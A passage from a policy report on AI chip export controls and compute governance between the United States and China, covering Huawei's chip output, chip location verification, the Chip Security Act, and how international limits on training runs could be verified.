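| 100,000 Nvidia B300s | 1 day | 9 days | 86 days |

In 2025, Huawei's researchers reported 30% utilisation on about 6,000 chips. A cluster of 100,000 would have more failures and slower links between distant chips. DeepSeek could not complete a training run on Huawei's Ascend chips even with Huawei's help. If utilisation fell to 15%, the run would take 77 days, which is inconvenient but hardly prohibitive.

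The supply of chips is also uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 320,000 950DT chips in 2026, but 240,000 of them depend on Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that may not have arrived in time. The other 80,000, which use smuggled HBM, would still finish the run in 48 days.

Chinese developers don't have to use Ascends, either. Together they can use chips, including foreign ones, with computing power equal to about 4.6 million H100s. At 30% utilisation, these chips could together perform 10^26 operations in about ten hours. Nobody could link them all for a single run, but a run at the threshold would need only a small fraction of China's computing power.

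The gap matters much more above the threshold. If a Chinese developer somehow got all 320,000 of the 950DTs and trained on them for 100 days, it could perform about 8 × 10^26 operations. An American developer with a million B300s could perform 1.2 × 10^28 in the same time, 14 times as many. The Chinese run would also use a year's supply of Huawei's best chips, leaving none for experiments, other developers or users. The American run would need only about a sixth of the chips Nvidia makes in a year.

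It is too late to stop China from training any model above 10^26 operations, but restricting chips can still give American developers several times as many large projects as Chinese developers, or much larger ones.

### Checking where a chip is

IFP expects American-designed chips to provide about 65% of Chinese developers' computing power in 2027. Functions built into chips could in principle apply to that share, but Nvidia would have to include them before selling the chips, or operators would have to agree to install them in a later software update.

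Location verification is the simplest function. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, the chip cannot be further away than

d = c × t / 2

where c is the speed of light and t the time for the round trip. If a server in Singapore gets a reply in 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 750 km. The nearest part of China is nearly 2,000 km away, so the chip is not in China. A smuggler can delay a signal but cannot make it arrive early, which means a chip in Shanghai can't pass for one in Singapore unless someone extracts its key and answers from there.

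The method is less reliable for showing that a chip has moved than for showing that it hasn't. A slow reply may mean that the chip has moved or that the network is congested, and a chip that sends no reply may be switched off. Regulators would have to treat slow or missing replies as reasons to investigate, not as proof of smuggling. Data centres near a Chinese border would need a timing server very close by.

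Sastry and colleagues also discuss stronger functions. A chip could limit how fast it exchanges data with others, which would make large training clusters hard to build but leave the chip useful for smaller jobs. Other designs could disable a chip remotely or require several parties to approve a risky training run before it starts. These functions would let a government enforce rules directly, but one that can stop a chip is far more dangerous in the wrong hands than one that only proves where the chip is.

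### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in May 2025, would require location checks or something similar on exported AI chips. A June 2026 version from the House Rules Committee (2026) would give the Commerce Department a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on any covered chip exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country.

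The mechanism need not be in the chip. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a March version of the bill that also allows periodic audits of the buyer's site and lets the Commerce Department choose. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal experience, objects that inspections must be random or at very short notice, or an operator can move the evidence first. Inspections can also leave a lot unresolved, as in the Megaspeed case, where Nvidia's audit could not find about 50,000 chips. A signed reply from each chip would have resolved the question much faster.

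The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's own staff had told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not comment. Foster has an interest in the bill's success, but a timed, signed reply is fairly ordinary engineering.

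By July, senators were planning to attach the act and two others to the annual defence bill, according to the Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). The other two are the MATCH Act, which concerns chipmaking equipment, and the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate banking committee, backed all three bills on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His was the last approval needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

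Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026) reports that the defence bill now before Congress takes language from all three. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) attributes lawmakers' support partly to new criticism of Huang and Nvidia from both parties. The bill was not yet law on 9 December, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. If this one passes in December with its one-year deadline intact, the mechanisms may not be compulsory until the end of 2027. The requirement would not affect the smuggled chips already in China, which are equivalent to as many as 1.3 million H100s.

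### Tracking, backdoors and China's objections

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location features would make American chips and the systems that use them less secure. The risk depends on the design. A chip that only signs a random number reveals its location but gives an attacker little else to exploit. But a remote shut-off would let anyone who stole the right keys disable a data centre, including an American one.

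China has made a similar complaint. When its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20 in July 2025, it asked about "backdoor" risks and pointed to American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches. In July 2026 Beijing also objected to the three chip bills, this time calling them a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

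These objections suit a government that wants companies to buy Ascends, but few governments would want a rival to know where their most important computers are, let alone be able to switch them off. Compulsory tracking would therefore give Chinese buyers, and some buyers in countries that don't trust Washington, another reason to prefer Huawei. The effect on sales should be small while Huawei is short of chips, but it will grow if Huawei's supply does. The best time for Washington to introduce tracking is therefore while buyers have few alternatives.

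### Why a compute limit decays

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of getting more from each dollar of computing. The access effect lets more developers afford a given level of performance. The performance effect lets every developer reach a higher level for the same money. In the paper's illustration, the biggest investor is the first to train a model with some new capability. As efficiency improves further, a developer with a moderate budget can train one too, and later so can one with a small budget.

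A threshold or an export limit is a fixed amount of compute, so the access effect weakens it over time. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At the central rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would need only 10^25 operations 27 months from now. The same tenfold drop would take 17 months at the fast end of the range and nearly four years at the slow end. The estimate used models from 2012 to 2023, and newer methods such as distillation could make the decline faster for developers who are catching up.

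DeepSeek's V3 was one of the strongest open models in the world when it came out in late 2024, but its training did not reach even the European compute threshold. DeepSeek reported 2.8 million GPU-hours of training, which comes to about 6 × 10^24 operations if the chips ran at 30% of their peak 8-bit speed.

Limits on total supply decay too. If effective computing power grows 7.8-fold a year, the rate used earlier for chips and methods together, doubling the gap between the two countries delays China by only

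ln 2 / ln 7.8 ≈ 0.34 years, or about four months.

Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement could raise Washington's lead in 2027 from six-fold to 12-fold, which would gain it roughly four months. Four months may matter a lot if AI is progressing quickly, but Washington would need to decide in advance how to use them.

The usual reply is that better methods also help the leaders (the performance effect). Whoever has the most compute can apply the same methods to a bigger run, so new capabilities, including dangerous ones, should usually appear first among the largest developers. Regulators who keep a threshold near the frontier can therefore catch a capability when it is new, though they will miss later models that reach it with less compute. That leaves time to test the first model, fix vulnerable software or prepare other defences before the later ones arrive. This is a good argument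 for using thresholds as an early warning, but not for expecting them to keep a capability out of China permanently.

A chip limit also constrains how much work China can do with its models, and it does so for longer than it constrains which models China can train. At the speed Huawei reported from its CloudMatrix test, each chip could produce about 97 streams of text at once, so 100,000 chips could produce nearly 10 million. Better software would raise that number, but a country with seven times as many equally good chips could still run seven times as many agents.

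Controlling chips does little to prevent a single harmful use, though. As Sastry and colleagues note, one user needs far less compute to run a model than its developer needed to train it, and governments have even less control when the weights are public. Some narrow models can also be dangerous even though they take little compute to train. Sastry and colleagues recommend that governments leave small-scale computing alone and periodically review what they control. The EU can change its threshold without passing a new law, and SB 53 calls for annual reviews of its definitions. But if regulators cut their threshold tenfold every two years or so to keep covering a capability as it takes less compute to train, they would soon be supervising hundreds of developers instead of a handful.

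### How Beijing uses compute

China already governs AI through compute, mostly to build more of it and direct where it goes. Under a 2022 plan called "East Data, West Computing", the government steers data centres towards hubs, including some in western provinces with cheap electricity. A 2023 plan set a target of 300 exaflops (300 billion billion operations a second) of national computing power by 2025, with 35% of it for AI. The electricity discounts for Chinese chips and the ban on foreign ones in state-funded data centres are also forms of allocation, since they influence who gets compute and whose chips they use.

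China's main AI rules focus on services offered to the public. Since 2022, providers of recommendation algorithms that could sway public opinion have had to register them. The 2023 measures on generative AI added security assessments for services that could have the same effect and made providers responsible for illegal content. Neither set of rules has a training-compute threshold. The 2023 measures also exempt organisations that develop a model but do not offer it to the public in China, so a laboratory could train a model on 100,000 Ascend chips and use it internally without being subject to those measures.

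## Could the United States and China verify limits on AI when each makes its own chips?

The two countries could probably verify a limit on the largest training runs if each let the other's inspectors into its chip factories and data centres. A much lower limit would be far harder to enforce, because a few hundred hidden chips would be enough to break it. China's small output makes its chips easier to count, but outsiders don't know its chipmakers' yields or how many chips and parts it has in storage. So far the two governments have agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, but they haven't agreed on any limit.

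### A treaty with numbers in it

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains a full draft treaty. The institute is an American organisation that wants governments to halt progress towards AI much smarter than humans. The treaty would ban any training run above 10^24 operations. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek's R1 model took about four times that much. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and developers could use only methods on an approved list.

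Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. This rule supports the ban because 16 H100s running at 30% of their peak 8-bit speed would need more than three years to perform 10^24 operations.

The United States and China would run the treaty together, and each would have a veto. The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods, because such methods would let developers do more with the same number of operations. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that inspectors could check training code for banned methods, but only on chips they already monitor.

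Other proposals allow much larger training runs. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight sets of proposals, four of which set a limit on training. Of the other three limits, one is 10^25 operations and two are 10^27.

### From the factory to the calculation

Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into three tasks: tracking new chips, finding existing ones, and making sure monitored chips follow the rules. They expect the first and third to work with enough access, but think finding existing chips becomes impossible as the limit falls.

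Inspectors would track new chips from the factory through packaging to a registered data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is feasible because so few companies make advanced chips, EUV machines and HBM. But their list of those companies leaves out the Chinese companies SMIC and CXMT.

The Chinese supply chain is also short, so inspectors could cover most of it by watching SMIC, the Hua Hong group, Huawei's own factories, two HBM makers and a few packaging plants. But they would need the Chinese government's permission. Koopmanschap and Barten's plan would stop production at any factory that inspectors cannot track. Applying that rule to SMIC would shut down China's main source of advanced chips.

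Most American-designed chips come from Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. Scher and colleagues suggest copying an arrangement for nuclear power, under which Taiwan accepts international inspections without being a party to the treaty that requires them.

For chips already in use, owners would declare their data centres and inspectors would count the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says inspectors could start immediately, using security cameras to confirm that chips are not moved. Inspectors could also check buildings for hidden rooms and compare declarations with the records of companies that supply data-centre equipment, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). Scientific advisers to the United Nations (2025) warn that reports from developers cannot replace outside checks like these.

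Inspectors would then have to find out what the chips compute. Power meters and network monitors can show whether a cluster is busy and whether its activity looks like training. To check a declared training run in more detail, inspectors can repeat parts of it:

1. The developer saves copies of the model at regular intervals, along with the code and data used between them.
2. Inspectors choose some intervals at random and rerun them.
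3. If the declared code and data do not turn one saved copy into the next, the declaration is false.

If 1% of the intervals were false, checking 300 intervals would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of catching at least one of the false ones. Rerunning can't reveal work that the developer never declared, so inspectors also need to account for the rest of the chips' time.

Two supply chains make this step harder. Chinese officials already suspect that Nvidia's chips contain backdoors, and American inspectors would have similar doubts about security functions designed by Huawei. Measuring power and network traffic from outside the chip avoids much of this problem, but Koopmanschap and Barten say it is an open question whether such measurements can cover every case.

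### How a yield error hides a cluster

Suppose inspectors know that SMIC processes 43,200 wafers a year for the Ascend 950 but have to estimate the yield. Each wafer has room for 176 dies, and each chip needs two. If 35% of the dies and 80% of the finished packages work, the inspectors should expect

43,200 × 176 × 0.35 / 2 × 0.8 ≈ 1.06 million chips.

If 40% of the dies work instead, Huawei has about 1.22 million chips. The extra 150,000 have the computing power of about 78,000 H100s. At 30% utilisation, they could perform 10^26 operations in 25 days.

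The table shows how many hidden chips a developer would need to reach each limit in 100 days, and the smallest error in the yield estimate that would hide them.

| Limit (operations) | Ascend 950s needed | Yield error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 390 | 0.01 |
| 10^25 | 3,900 | 0.13 |
| 10^26 | 39,000 | 1.3 |
| 10^27 | 390,000 | 13 |

Yields change from month to month as a foundry improves its process, so it would be hard to estimate them to within even 1.3 percentage points. Inspectors would have to count finished chips at the packaging plants instead of estimating their number from wafer counts.

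They could also count HBM stacks. If the hidden chips were 950DTs, Huawei would need at least 600,000 stacks, and Chinese companies make so little HBM that diverting that many should be noticeable. This check doesn't work for the 950PR, which probably uses ordinary memory and makes up half of Huawei's expected 2026 output.

SMIC makes phone and AI chips on the same production lines, so it could also mislabel AI wafers as phone wafers. Mislabeling 1,000 wafers a month, less than 2% of SMIC's advanced capacity, could give Huawei almost 300,000 extra chips a year if it had enough memory for them. Huawei could also stockpile dies and HBM before a treaty took effect and assemble them later at a plant that inspectors did not know about.

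China's largest uncounted stock of AI chips is probably smuggled Nvidia chips. The gap between the low and high ends of Epoch AI's smuggling estimate is about 17 times the hidden stock in the yield example. Nvidia's sales records might help inspectors trace these chips, but the current owners would have little reason to declare them without an amnesty.

China would also have to check American declarations, and the gap in output would put it at a disadvantage. A 1% undercount of Nvidia's 2026 output would miss 230,000 H100-equivalents, about a quarter of Huawei's expected output that year.

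### Looking for undeclared data centres

A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and fits in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres, where its large cooling equipment would look out of place. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which software examining satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four below it. With 1,000 H100s, the cooling equipment looks like a supermarket's or a hotel's, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. An owner who tried to hide a site could probably make it harder to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten say outsiders cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

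The weakness of Chinese chips makes a high limit on computation easier to verify. At 2 kilowatts per chip, a 10-megawatt site could run 5,000 Ascend 950s or 5,000 Nvidia B300s. At 30% utilisation, the Ascends would need more than two years to perform 10^26 operations, while the B300s would need less than six months. A hidden Chinese cluster that could break a high limit quickly would therefore have to be large enough for satellites to spot, unless it used foreign chips. This advantage disappears with a limit of 10^24 operations, because the Ascends could reach it in eight days.

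A developer could also spread a training run over many small sites. Communication between sites slows training, but better distributed training methods would make each site harder to find.

State secrecy also makes limits harder to verify, but it sometimes fails. People familiar with the Shenzhen EUV project talked to reporters within a year of the prototype's completion. A secret AI project would also need many engineers and suppliers, any of whom might talk.

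The importance of hidden computing power depends on the agreement's purpose. Under Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project, the United States and China would each regulate their own companies and verify what the other is doing. In Rodriguez and Cox's summary, Plan A argues that verification is feasible because about 99% of AI computing power is in large data centres that owners could declare, and the checking hardware would add 0.1–1% to the cost of a new data centre. But 1% of the computing power available to Chinese developers is about 46,000 H100-equivalents, which could perform 10^26 operations in six weeks if someone managed to link them all.

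Plan A argues that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with declared projects. That would be enough for an agreement meant to stop either country from secretly pulling ahead, but not for a ban like Scher and colleagues', which fails if anyone breaks it.

### How long a lead would a slowdown need?

Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, wants American developers to slow down while the United States keeps China behind. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that AI companies admit independent evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on common limits, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined American legislation. One measure would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to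 develop the next one.

Amodei supports talks with China on safety but also "holding the line on export controls". On this view, the United States can use its lead to gain time for safety work while the controls stop China from catching up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Amodei rejects a full pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

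In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) replies for the AI Futures Project that the lead is far too short. Lifland thinks making superintelligent AI safe will take many years of slower progress, which would probably require a deal with China. In the group's model, the 60–90 day wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months.

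Delays of that size would fit within the current American lead of six to nine months, but a delay of several years would not. If effective computing power grows 7.8-fold a year, as in the earlier formula, a two-year lead would require 7.8² ≈ 61 times as much computing power as China has. Even the 17-fold advantage in Rhodium Group's most favourable scenario would provide a lead of only about 17 months. Amodei's plan could therefore work without Beijing's cooperation if safety researchers need a few extra months, but chip controls cannot plausibly provide the time that Lifland wants.

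A US slowdown might also slow China somewhat. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that Chinese companies would then have less capable American models to draw on, and suggests starting with US rules and extending them abroad later.

### Would a wide gap make agreement likelier?

China's Commerce Ministry called Amodei's September essay "further proof" that the United States was seeking technological hegemony in AI, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei accepts the need for Chinese cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models.

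To verify limits on AI, inspectors would need to visit SMIC's factories, learn its yields and see which foreign machines it depends on. If China expects Washington to use this information for its next round of export controls, it has a good reason to keep inspectors out. In *The Race to What*, Bauschard (2026) also asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. China might invest even more in chips, or start a secret project that treaty inspectors would later have to find.

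Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A would appeal to Beijing because it gives China access to algorithms and time to catch up, but those are the terms Washington is most likely to reject. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a large American lead as containment.

A wide gap still helps an agreement in some ways. The leader can slow down without being overtaken at once, and a small hidden project is less dangerous because it starts so far behind. A halt also keeps the weaker side from falling further behind. The United States also has something to offer, because China wants better chips.

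Near-parity would make it easier to find terms that both sides consider fair. Each would give up about as much as the other, and neither could expect to win a race easily. But each would also have more to fear from cheating, since a modest secret effort could decide who was ahead. By then, China would probably also be making far more chips in more factories, which would make them harder to count.

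Countries have accepted unequal terms in arms control agreements before, but such agreements may not last. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for strict limits, because it made the leading naval powers scrap dozens of large warships. Japan accepted a smaller battleship fleet than Britain or the United States under the treaty, but in 1934 it gave notice that it was leaving.

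The type of limit could matter as much as the size of the gap. If both countries froze their stocks of chips, the United States would keep its roughly seven-fold lead, which Beijing would be unlikely to accept. If both capped training runs at 10^26 operations, they could train their largest models with the same amount of computing power. The United States would give up more under that cap, though it could still run many more copies of its models. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead under their treaty.

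A wide gap therefore seems better suited to modest agreements, such as sharing information about accidents or slowing down for a few months, which don't require either country to accept a permanent position. A long freeze looks more likely near parity, but only if inspectors have learned to count chips before Chinese production grows much larger. *Verification for International AI Governance* argues that research and policy changes made now could reduce the cost and security risks of later inspections.

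### Trump and Xi in September and November

Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Amodei describes it as a hotline for reporting incidents. The channel resembles the first stage of Scher and colleagues' plan, which starts with transparency and confidence-building before moving on to limits.

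The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third summit of the year. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence but not how to define it. In its official account, China promised more cooperation on AI and an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability", according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). Neither report mentions a limit on training or any inspections.

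Chips were a source of conflict at the summit, but no announced deal covered them. The American rule on remote access took effect on the day the leaders met, and China's Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (EconoTimes, 2026) also found no new agreement on advanced technology.

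Both governments seem to be handling chips mainly as a trade dispute, separately from AI safety. China's strongest leverage is also in trade, because it can restrict exports of gallium, germanium and antimony. It had suspended a ban on selling them to the United States, but the suspension was due to expire in late November. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, told China Money Network that Beijing needed to stop the "spiral" of export controls and should negotiate intensively before the G20 summit in Miami in December. If those talks produce a deal on chips, it may well cover how many China can buy but not how either country would count the ones it makes.
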